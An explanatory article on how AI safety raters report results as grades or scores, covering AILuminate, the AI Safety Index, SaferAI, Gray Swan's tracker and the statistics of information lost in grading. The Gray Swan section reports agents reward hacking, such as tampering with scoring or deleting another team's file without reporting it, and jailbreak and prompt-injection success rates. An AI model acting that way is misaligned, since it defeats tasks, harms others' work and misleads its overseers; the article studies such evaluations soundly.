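# Grades or scores for AI safety ratings: what coarse scales lose and what they make comparable

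## What a safety rating is, and what grades and scores are for

A safety rating is a judgement that one organization publishes about the quality or risk of another's product or conduct. Marine insurers in London used ratings of ships in the 1760s. Investors use ratings of bonds, and in the past few years buyers and governments have begun to use ratings of AI systems and the companies that build them. Every rater has to choose whether to publish a precise number, a word or letter that covers a range of numbers, or only a yes or no. The choice affects what readers learn, what they can compare, and what the rated companies try to improve.

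Heron is an invented chatbot that a company sells for answering customers' questions. A testing body sends Heron 10,000 prompts that its staff wrote to draw out dangerous or illegal answers, and it counts 320 unsafe responses. It could publish the result as "3.2% unsafe responses", as "Good" (having decided beforehand that Good covers rates above 2% and below 6%), or as "Pass", with 6% as the limit.

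Suppose a buyer is choosing between Heron, at 3.2%, and a rival at 5.8%. The scores show that the rival gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers. The grades don't show this difference, since both systems are Good, and a "Pass" wouldn't distinguish either of them from a system at 0.5%. But the buyer may mistake 3.2% for the share of ordinary customers who will get a dangerous answer, when the tester chose provocative prompts.

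A regulator who must permit or forbid Heron has less use for the decimal, because a pass-or-fail rating already matches that choice. But the rater set the 6% limit. If the regulator would tolerate at most 3% in a homework helper for children, the score shows that Heron is just over that limit, while "Pass" and "Good" don't show whether Heron meets it. An insurer that covers Heron's owner against lawsuits could in principle set a premium for every tenth of a point, but it would need claims data that link unsafe-response rates to losses. Without such data, it may be able to justify only one premium per grade.

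If Heron's developer cuts the rate from 3.2% to 2.3%, the score improves but the grade does not change. A further cut to 1.9% raises the grade to "Very Good". A pass/fail result would not reflect either improvement.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking association. The benchmark gives each system a single top-level grade so that nontechnical users can decide whether to release, buy or permit it. For experts and developers, it also gives separate grades for 12 kinds of hazard.

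### The basic terms

A score is a rating on a fine numerical scale, such as a percentage or an average to two decimals. A grade is one of a few ordered classes, each covering a range of scores. A cut-off is the score at which one grade ends and the next begins, so a scale with *k* cut-offs has *k* + 1 grades. Heron's rater uses four cut-offs (0.1%, 2%, 6% and 12%) to give five grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. A pass line is a single cut-off (*k* = 1) that divides everything into accepted and not accepted.

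Resolution is the smallest difference between two rated things that a scale can show. A percentage to one decimal place resolves differences of 0.1 points, or ten answers in Heron's 10,000. The resolution of a grade depends on where the scores fall. Systems with 201 and 599 unsafe answers are both rated Good, although they differ by almost 400 answers, but a system with 600, just one more, is rated Fair.

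A numerical rating can still be coarse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which AI developers set out how they will manage severe risks. It marks each criterion from 0 to 100%, but its assessors choose from fixed steps, about 10 points apart near the ends of the scale and 25 points apart in the middle, so the percentage on any one criterion is in effect a grade.

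High resolution does not make a rating accurate either. Measurement error is the difference between a measured score and the score that unlimited, faultless testing would give. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues think the largest source of error is the software that judges whether a response is unsafe. They designed it to miss few unsafe answers, so it flags many safe ones. They report that the resulting error band for one system can span several grades, so even a five-grade scale may be too fine for some measurements.

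A composite is one overall rating that combines ratings of several separate qualities. One example is the AI Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which bases each company's letter grade on 37 indicators in six domains, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads five domains, while OpenAI leads the sixth, risk assessment. Someone who cared mainly about risk assessment would pick the wrong company from the overall grade, even if it were given as a score to two decimals. Heron's 3.2% has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the 320 unsafe answers might nearly all concern privacy or nearly all concern suicide.

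Bunching and rescaling can happen once people rely on a scale. Bunching is a pile-up of rated products just on the better side of a cut-off. Rescaling means moving the cut-offs so that a grade becomes harder or easier to earn.

### Three older systems

Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships against published technical rules. The shipowner pays the society, and *The changing role of classification societies in international shipping practice* (2008) says this forces the society in the end to heed the owner's opinion. Insurers, charterers, banks and buyers read the result, which today is normally just "in class" or "out of class".

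Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P publish letter grades for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), the borrower usually pays for the rating, although some agencies charge investors who subscribe. Investors and insurance regulators read the grades.

Energy labels in the European Union show a class from A to G on fridges, televisions and other appliances. The maker supplies the label and in most cases declares the class itself under official test rules, while national authorities check some of the products. The class is therefore a self-declared grade on a public scale, which strictly falls outside the definition of a rating. Shoppers read the label, and the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) notes that governments which subsidise labelled products must direct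 the money to the highest classes that contain a significant number of products.

### Three kinds of comparability

Comparability is the degree to which the same rating means the same thing across products, raters and years. A scale can be comparable in one of these ways but not the others.

To make products comparable, a rater must put each one through the same test under the same conditions, which is hard to do with AI. Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through the developers' own online services, which may add safeguards, and ran others as openly available models, whose safety filters the user may have to switch on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts ten models on one scale using developers' own reports, public disclosures and independent benchmarks, with 13 of the 70 underlying values estimated. It acknowledges that a common scale does not make the tests equivalent. Stanford HAI's *AI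 Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that every model tested became less safe when testers used prompts designed to break its defences. The same grade would therefore mean something different depending on which of these tests produced it.

Shared rules can help a grade mean the same thing from one rater to the next. More than 50 organisations offer some form of ship classification. The leading ones belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose *Classification societies* (2022) explains how they keep the meaning of "in class" consistent. The members agree minimum technical requirements and write them into their own rules. A member may be stricter, and may sometimes declare a reservation with technical reasons, but the common rules for the hulls of bulk carriers and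 double-hull oil tankers allow no reservations. Credit rating agencies have no such shared rules. US rules require each agency to use its own symbols consistently, and the SEC reports that insurance regulators see growing discrepancies between agencies' ratings of the same security. Years earlier, a request from Congress about common terms had led to the SEC's *Credit Rating Standardization Study* (2012). According to the lawyer Steve Quinlivan, the SEC staff recommended no further action on either identical terminology or tying each grade to a range of default probabilities.

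Ratings from different years stop being comparable when the test or the cut-offs change. When the EU rescaled its energy labels, an unchanged appliance could go from A+++ to B or C. The European Commission (2021) told shoppers that a worse letter did not mean the old rating had been wrong, and that comparing an old label with a new one was "not meaningful". AILuminate's standard can also move by design, because four of its five grades depend on how a system compares with a reference drawn from the best openly available models of modest size. If Heron's rater worked this way, and the reference improved from 4% unsafe responses this year to 2% next year, an unchanged Heron would drop from Good to Fair. Its score would still be 3.2% if the rater kept the same prompts and judged answers the same way.

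Two careful testers will agree on "Good" more often than on "3.2%" because the grade covers a range of results, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Suppose a second tester uses harder prompts and finds 5.5% for Heron where the first found 3.2%. Both publish "Good". If another chatbot gets 4% on the easier prompts and, in the same proportion, 6.9% on the harder ones, one tester publishes "Good" and the other "Fair". Grading comes after measuring, so it cannot remove a difference in prompts, conditions or judgement, and it can add a new one. Two raters who run an identical test and both find 3.2% will publish different grades if one ends "Good" at 6% and the other ends it at 3%.

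### Ratings and risk tiers

A risk tier determines which duties apply, whereas a rating is a judgement of how good or how risky something is. A tier can still look just like a grade, because both can be expressed as a handful of ordered, named classes.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, attaches demanding duties to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and requires only transparency for certain others. A system is classed as high-risk mainly because of its purpose. A recruitment tool that gave unsafe answers to 0.1% of test prompts would still be high-risk, while a video game character that gave them to 9% might not be. Developers' own capability levels work similarly. A company may commit to stronger security and safeguards once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Reaching that level doesn't mean the model behaves badly, and the same model could deserve an excellent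 safety rating because its safeguards hold.

Regulators can also turn a rating into a tier. US state insurance regulators, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), convert an agency's credit rating into their own designation for reporting and reserving (NAIC, *Rating Agencies*). The better the rating, the less capital an insurer has to hold against the investment. If an agency rates an investment too highly, the insurer holds too little capital against it, and insurers have a reason to look for the most generous agency. The NAIC stopped relying on agency ratings for residential and commercial mortgage-backed securities after the 2008 financial crisis exposed how badly the agencies had rated them, but it still relies on agency ratings for other assets. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that in August 2026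 the regulators were considering whether to start vetting the agencies and had received about 90 pages of objections. A law or procurement rule that used an AI safety grade would depend on the rater in the same way.

### The case for grades and the case for scores

The argument for coarse grades starts from the fact that people have to act, and that most of their possible actions come in very few kinds. Someone who has never studied the benchmark has no idea whether 3.2% is a good result. The rater has tested many systems and does know, and a grade passes that knowledge on. A grade can also spare readers from differences that don't matter or that the test cannot really detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) builds on this idea: each step of the energy label should correspond to significant savings of energy and money. People seem to like the result. In the survey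 behind the European Commission's report, which covered about 20,000 recent buyers of labelled products, more than 90% found the label easy or very easy to understand. (What people report about their own understanding is weaker evidence than a test of it would be.)

The argument for fine scores is that readers should choose their own cut-offs. Testing can't establish that 6% unsafe responses is tolerable and 6.1% is not, because that depends on who will use the system and how much harm an unsafe answer could do them. Given the scores, a school, a bank and a regulator can each set a different cut-off. Any of them can also convert the scores into grades, which can't be done in reverse. A rater can print a margin of error beside a score, while a grade of "Good" on its own doesn't show that the system came within a few answers of "Fair". The European Union's energy labelling regulation uses letter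 grades but asks that most labels also show absolute energy consumption, so that customers can predict how a purchase will affect their bills.

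## How today's AI safety ratings report their results

Four organizations that rate AI safety publish their results in different forms. MLCommons counts unsafe answers and publishes a word such as "Good". The Future of Life Institute collects letter grades from experts, averages them, and publishes both the average and an overall letter grade. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, publishes percentages that combine scores its assessors choose from a fixed set of values. Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes the percentage of test runs in which a model misbehaved.

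### AILuminate: unsafe answers compared with a reference

MLCommons runs each official AILuminate test with 12,000 private prompts in each language, and it publishes another 12,000 for practice. The prompts imitate users with little or moderate expertise who mean harm or are vulnerable themselves. Each conversation is one prompt and one answer. A group of language models labels every answer safe or unsafe, and people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons keeps the method for combining the models' labels secret because, as Ghosh and colleagues explain, a developer who knew it could use it to get a perfect score.

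MLCommons divides a system's percentage of unsafe answers by a reference system's, so a ratio of 2 means twice the reference's percentage. The last column below shows the cut-offs the rule gives when 4% of the reference system's answers are unsafe, which are the cut-offs of Heron's rater.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers if the reference is at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
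| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Above 0.1%, up to 2% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Above 2%, below 6% |
| Fair | Ratio of 1.5 or more, below 3 | 6% or more, below 12% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 12% or more |

The overall grade pools the answers to all prompts, so a hazard with more prompts counts for more. Each hazard has its own reference score. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 3% of privacy prompts and 0.5% of weapons prompts, a system with 2% unsafe answers on both would be graded Good on privacy and Poor on weapons.

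Grades depend heavily on the choice of reference. MLCommons takes the two systems that do best on the test among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. This guarantees that at least two systems which almost anyone can obtain will be rated Good or better. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English results for 15 systems, most of them from 2024. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, is Very Good, so it gave at most half as many unsafe answers as the reference. If MLCommons had used the better of the two scores, the same answers would have led to different grades. Gemma would have been its own reference, with a ratio of 1 and a grade of Good, and the system that actually set the standard would have had a ratio of at least 2 and a grade of Fair or Poor.

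Eight of the 15 systems are rated Good, four Very Good, two Fair and one Poor. None is rated Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues set the 0.1% limit for Excellent well beyond what systems could achieve at the time, to encourage progress.

The overall grade is supposed to help people make yes-or-no decisions, but the scale has five grades and no pass line, so a buyer still has to decide whether Good is enough. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art, and warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. A grade relative to the state of the art may be enough for a company choosing among similar chatbots. It is less help to a school deciding whether to allow any chatbot, because every available system might be too risky for its pupils.

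AILuminate version 1.1 changed little about the grades. The French results use the same five grades and the same rule. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) contains the February 2025 announcement. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* uses the 1.1 version number, but MLCommons' overview of its benchmarks still lists the safety test as 1.0.

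A system's grade can differ between English and French. Mistral Large with a filter on its output is Good in English and Very Good in French, while Gemma 2 9b is Very Good in English and Good in French. Readers can't tell from the grades alone whether Mistral's system gave fewer unsafe answers in French or was compared with a weaker reference. Systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia can't be compared because MLCommons left them out. Their providers either prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results.

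A draft companion test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the grade cut-offs at 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% unsafe answers. The last three are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference score, which is therefore about 15.4%. Under these cut-offs, a system that the test judged unsafe on a fifth of its prompts would be graded Good. The true share of unsafe answers would probably be lower, since the judging software flags many safe answers as unsafe. Even so, someone who took "Good" to mean "rarely gives a dangerous answer" would be badly wrong, and would have seen this from the percentage.

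Of the 39 unnamed systems in that test, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Of these, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two, including five that went from Good to Poor. The other four kept their grade, but the attacks may still have affected them. With a reference at 15.4%, a system could go from 8% unsafe answers to 23% and still be graded Good.

### The AI Safety Index: from letters to averages and back

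The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies using expert judgement. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute asked them to apply absolute standards, so in principle a company's grade shouldn't fall because its rivals have improved.

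This freedom lets an expert give weight to what matters most, but it makes the letter grades harder to compare. The Institute reports that most large developers have dropped earlier bans on military uses of their systems, but that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Reviewers also disagreed about what to conclude when a company discloses almost nothing. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that the companies had no reported cases of retaliation.

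The Institute converts the letters into numbers using the American grade-point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling far more capable AI, therefore counts as much as information sharing, at one sixth of the total each. OpenAI has a D+ in existential safety and a B− in information sharing.

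The last step turns the average back into a letter, which requires a rule for numbers that fall between two letters. Suppose three reviewers give a company B−, B− and C+. Their average is (2.7 + 2.7 + 2.3)/3 = 2.57, which is closer to B− than to C+. But all nine overall grades in the summer table are consistent with rounding down, so that C+ covers averages from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Under that rule, the company would get a C+, even though two of the three reviewers gave it a B−.

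Rounding down had an odd effect on the three leading companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |

OpenAI's letter grade fell from winter to summer and Google DeepMind's did not, although Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much. In winter, OpenAI had the same grade as Anthropic and a higher grade than Google DeepMind. By summer, it had a lower grade than Anthropic and the same grade as Google DeepMind, even though its lead over Google DeepMind in the scores had grown slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27.

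If five reviewers graded all six domains, one reviewer changing one grade from C+ to C would lower a company's overall score by 0.3/(5 × 6), or 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's decline of 0.03. Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the Institute added two indicators, so OpenAI's lower grade may have little to do with anything the company did.

The Future of Life Institute's report also contradicts itself about OpenAI's grade. The table gives a C with a downward arrow, while the text gives "C+, 2.28". The table is almost certainly right, because the same sentence of the text gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66. That fits rounding down, which would give OpenAI a C. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+ but Anthropic a B−. The C+ for OpenAI may be left over from the winter edition. The Institute's web page doesn't settle the question, because its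 grade key lists only A, B, C, D and F.

If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter instead of down, Anthropic would have a B−, xAI and DeepSeek would move from F to D−, and only Mistral would fail. Two of the Institute's main findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, therefore depend on rounding down. eWeek based its headline on the first. Rounding down is defensible, since a safety rater may prefer to err towards severity. But although the numerical scores are the same either way, a reader who sees only the letters can't tell that the rater rounded down.

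### SaferAI: percentages built from steps

SaferAI rates only developers' frameworks for managing severe risks. Its 2025 study assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Assessors mark each criterion on a scale with fixed steps, and SaferAI combines the marks using set weights, whereas the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how to weigh the indicators.

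The weights turn a few coarse steps into a total that looks precise. If a criterion carries 4% of the total weight (an invented figure), moving a company up a 25-point step in the middle of the scale raises its total by one point. A 10-point step near the top adds only 0.4. So a one-point difference between two companies could come from one judgement about one criterion. Readers can trace that judgement if the rater publishes the marks for each criterion, which they can't do with an average of confidential letter grades.

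In the 2025 study, the totals ran from 8% to 35%. It isn't quite fair to read these as failing school marks. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 52%. The leading companies were therefore some way behind what their peers had collectively shown to be possible, and the remaining 48 points were for things that no company was doing fully. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

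For the safety frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, but its own reviewers choose the grades. The best grade in that domain in summer 2026 was Anthropic's B−. Most people would think better of a B− than of 35%, though the two results rest on similar questions. Companies had also revised their frameworks between the two ratings. Because of the shared evidence, agreement between SaferAI and this part of the Index is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent raters. For the domain on existential safety, the Institute also uses another rater's work, a record of companies' published safety research from Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch.

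### Gray Swan: how often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on 1 December 2026, contains 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent technically completes a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. An agent has cheated if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

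The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

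These figures have no cut-offs, so a reader can see that Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra but far less often than Grok 4.7. A grade would have to put Neon above or below some cut-off. But the 8.0% figure doesn't help a company decide whether to let Neon work unsupervised, because the scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, and ordinary work may offer more or fewer.

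An average over scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model that cheated on every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated on one run in 25 in every scenario. The first might be safe to use for anything except one kind of task, while the second would need monitoring on every kind of task. A breakdown by scenario would show this difference, which adding a decimal place to the average would not.

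Even within the tracker, the percentages measure different things. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports a 5.7% chance that an attacker breaks Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in one attempt. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, iAfrica reports a 2.5% chance of success within 15 attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different numbers of attempts. If each attempt on Neon had an independent 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.943^15, or about 59%. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, and some prompts work better than others.

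Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

### One company under three schemes

OpenAI appears in the results of three of these raters.

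| Scheme | What the rater examined | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0, English | GPT-4o's answers to single prompts | Good |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | The company's conduct, policies and disclosures | C (2.28) |
| The Index's safety frameworks domain | The company's plan for managing severe risks | C+ |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra working as an agent | 0.8% of runs |
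| Frontier Hazard Tracker, chemical misuse | GPT-6.2 Astra under jailbreak attacks | 1.4% within one attempt |

A C in the Index cannot be converted into a percentage in the tracker, because the results in this table describe different things. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since replaced. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still cheat on the tasks it is given. The Index also covers matters such as whistleblower protection and lobbying, which no test of a model can measure.

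Google's results show why Index grades can't be converted into cheating rates. Google DeepMind has one grade in the Index, a C, but the three Google models above cheated in 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8% of runs, so a conversion would have to turn the same C into three different rates. The two measures can also rank companies differently. xAI failed the Index with 0.65, well below Google DeepMind's 2.01, but Grok 4.7 cheated less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

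The standards behind the results also change for different reasons. GPT-4o's grade could drop because small open models became safer. A company's letter grade in the Index can change because a new reviewer joins the panel. Gray Swan's rates shouldn't change for either reason, but they would if it replaced its scenarios with harder ones.

Two ratings with the same name and unit can still be hard to convert into each other. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also measures how often models cheat. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan also counts an agent that reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, which an agent could do without breaking any stated rule. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the record of each run, and it treats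 its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a model had a rate of 2% at AISI and 4% at Gray Swan, the gap could come from the definitions, the tasks or the detection. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same models through both tests, then check that the relationship held for models neither rater had seen.

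## How much information is lost when a score becomes a grade

A reader who sees only "Good" has to guess the score behind it. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean score of all the systems in that grade. So one way to measure the cost of grading is to replace every score with the average of its grade and see how much of the original variation survives:

share of variance retained = variance of the grade averages ÷ variance of the original scores

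Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Grades retain the variance that remains when each product's score is replaced by the average for its grade. If four chatbots give 1%, 3%, 7% and 9% unsafe answers, their mean is 5% and their variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. A cut-off at 5% makes two grades with averages of 2% and 8%, whose variance is 9, so the two grades retain 90% of the original variance, while a single grade for all four would retain none.

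### The best possible cut-offs

Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and recommended groupings for scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, solved the same problem for electrical signals, which must be rounded to a limited number of levels for digital transmission. The solution, which engineers call the Lloyd–Max quantiser, puts each cut-off halfway between the averages of the two grades on either side, so that each score goes into the grade with the nearest average.

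If scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the mean, their variance is 1 and their density is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). By symmetry, the best cut-off between two grades is 0. The average score in the upper half is twice the integral of x·φ(x) from 0 to infinity, because only half of the products are there. The integral equals φ(0), or 1/√(2π), so the average is 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), or about 0.798. The lower half averages −0.798, so the variance of the two averages is 0.798² ≈ 2/π, or about 64% of the original.

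Calculating the loss for more grades requires a computer. The figures below for the normal distribution come from Max's results. Those for skewed scores come from errors that Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes calculated in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (2018). These errors are for an exponential distribution, in which most scores are low and progressively fewer are high, and for a distribution with a much heavier tail of extreme scores.

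| Grades | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 65% | 46% |
| 3 | 81% | 82% | 66% |
| 4 | 88% | 89% | 76% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 95% | 87% |

Adding a third grade reduces the information loss far more than adding a sixth. Max found that once a scale has many grades, doubling their number cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter.

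These percentages make the loss look somewhat small, because variance squares every distance. With five grades and normally distributed scores, 8% of the variance is lost, but the typical gap between a score and its grade's average is 28% of the scores' standard deviation (the square root of 0.08). With two grades, the typical gap is 60%.

The loss also matters to researchers testing whether a rating predicts anything. According to Cohen (1983), splitting one of two related measurements at its mean shrinks the correlation between them to 0.798 of its original size. If safety scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of later accidents, they would account for 25% of the variance in accidents. A pass/fail version split at the mean would have a correlation of 0.4 and account for 16%. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive"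 help doctors treat patients, but point out that statistical analysis doesn't need them.

The best cut-offs depend on what the grades are for. With five grades and normally distributed scores, the cut-offs that retain the most variance put about 11% of products in each outer grade, 24% in each of the next two and 30% in the middle. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that large central groups and small extreme ones are more efficient for normal data than groups of equal size. Equal fifths would retain 90% of the variance instead of 92%, but a shopper comparing two products picked at random would find them in the same grade 20% of the time instead of 23%. Among the 15 chatbots in AILuminate's English results, a third of all pairs share a grade.

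### Badly placed cut-offs and skewed scores

A rater seldom knows in advance how scores will be distributed, and poorly chosen cut-offs can lose more information than having too few grades. A single cut-off at *c* retains φ(*c*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)] of the variance in normally distributed scores, where *p* is the proportion of products that pass. This is 64% if half the products pass, 44% if 84% pass, and 12% if 98% pass.

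*Optimal binning of continuous traits* (Wu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) studies the scales that cattle breeders use to score the build of dairy cows. The outermost cut-offs are often placed three standard deviations from the mean, where they separate off very few animals. With three grades, this retains 3% of the variance, compared with 81% when the cut-offs are well placed. With five grades it retains 75%, still less than three well-placed grades. Evenly spaced cut-offs can work well, since Wu and colleagues found that six grades with the best even spacing retain 94.1% of the variance, almost as much as the best six grades of any kind.

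Skewed scores make it harder to guess where the cut-offs should go. For exponential scores, a cut-off that splits the products in half retains 48% of the variance, while the best cut-off, which separates the worst 20%, retains 65%. In the heavy-tailed case, the equal split retains only 20%, and the best single cut-off separates the worst 5% from the rest.

That last cut-off would be useless to most buyers, and real ratings can have a similar problem. The eight cheating rates quoted earlier from Gray Swan's tracker run from 0.8% to 62.8%. A single cut-off at 30% retains 93% of their variance because it separates the two very high rates from the other six. But it also gives the same grade to a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs and one that cheated in 18.6%.

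How large that loss is depends on whether readers care about differences in percentage points or about ratios. Suppose a rater is sorting six chatbots into four grades, and the safest has a tenth of Heron's unsafe-response rate. Equal-width bands might have cut-offs at 5%, 10% and 15%, while bands set by ratios might have them at 0.5%, 2% and 8%, each four times the one before.

| Unsafe responses | Grade with equal-width bands | Grade with ratio bands |
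|---|---|---|
| 0.32% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 3.2% (Heron) | 1 | 3 |
| 9% | 2 | 4 |
| 14% | 3 | 4 |
| 19% | 4 | 4 |

When rates are measured in percentage points, the equal-width bands retain 98% of the variance and the ratio bands retain 83%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the equal-width bands retain 80% and the ratio bands retain 98%.

Equal-width bands and ratio bands suit different buyers. If every chatbot answered a million prompts like those in the test, replacing the one at 19% with the one at 14% would prevent 50,000 unsafe answers, while replacing Heron with the safest would prevent 28,800. Someone who wants to reduce total harm and might buy any of the six should therefore care about percentage points, which equal-width bands are based on. But those bands don't help a buyer who would never consider a chatbot above 5%, since every chatbot on that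 shortlist has the top grade. Ratio bands seem better when serious buyers choose among the safest products, though they can still group very different chatbots together. AILuminate's "Very Good" runs from 0.1% to 2% when the reference is at 4%, so two chatbots with that grade can have unsafe-answer rates that differ nearly twentyfold.

### What the loss costs a buyer

Variance retained counts the loss of a difference between 14% and 19% whether or not anyone would act on that difference. Decision theory instead starts from what a reader does with the rating.

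Someone who has the score can always work out the grade, and can then do whatever they would have done if they had seen only the grade. So the score can't leave them worse off. In symbols, let *u*(*a*) be what an action *a* turns out to be worth to the reader. Then

E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | score)] ≥ E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | grade)]

where the inner expectation is the value the reader expects from an action after seeing the rating, and the outer one averages over all products. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem in 1951. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first, by merging results or adding random noise.

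The theorem also explains why a scale with more grades isn't always more useful. Heron's rater has five grades but no cut-off at 3%, so a school that tolerates at most 3% would do better with a single pass/fail cut-off at 3%. Nobody could work out either rating from the other, so each will suit some readers better.

A reader loses nothing when a score becomes a grade if every score within that grade would lead them to the same choice. Suppose six systems are on sale. A clinic will use any system that fails in at most 1% of uses, a bank any that fails in at most 2%, and an online shop any that fails in at most 5%. For all three buyers, the rater publishes only whether each system meets a 2% limit.

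| Failure rate | Clinic (1%) | Bank (2%) | Shop (5%) | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 0.8% | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 1.5% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 3% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Fail |
| 4% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Fail |
| 12% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Fail |

The bank makes no mistakes. The clinic accepts the system at 1.5%, which it should have rejected, and the shop turns down two systems it could have used. Both buyers' choices are reasonable, because the passing systems fail 0.93% of the time on average, which is within the clinic's limit, and the failing ones average 6.3%, which is above the shop's. Moving the pass line doesn't solve the problem. If all three buyers follow the published result, they make four wrong decisions with a line at 1% and five with a line at 5%.

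If the rater publishes the failure rates, each buyer can apply its own cut-off, and all 18 decisions are right. Four grades with cut-offs at 1%, 2% and 5% would work just as well for these three buyers, but a fourth buyer with a limit of 3.5% couldn't tell the system at 3% from the one at 4%.

Choosing the pass line by variance retained would have led to more mistakes here. The line at 5% retains 90% of the variance and the line at 2% only 47%, but that is because the system at 12% is so far from the others, and no buyer wanted that system anyway.

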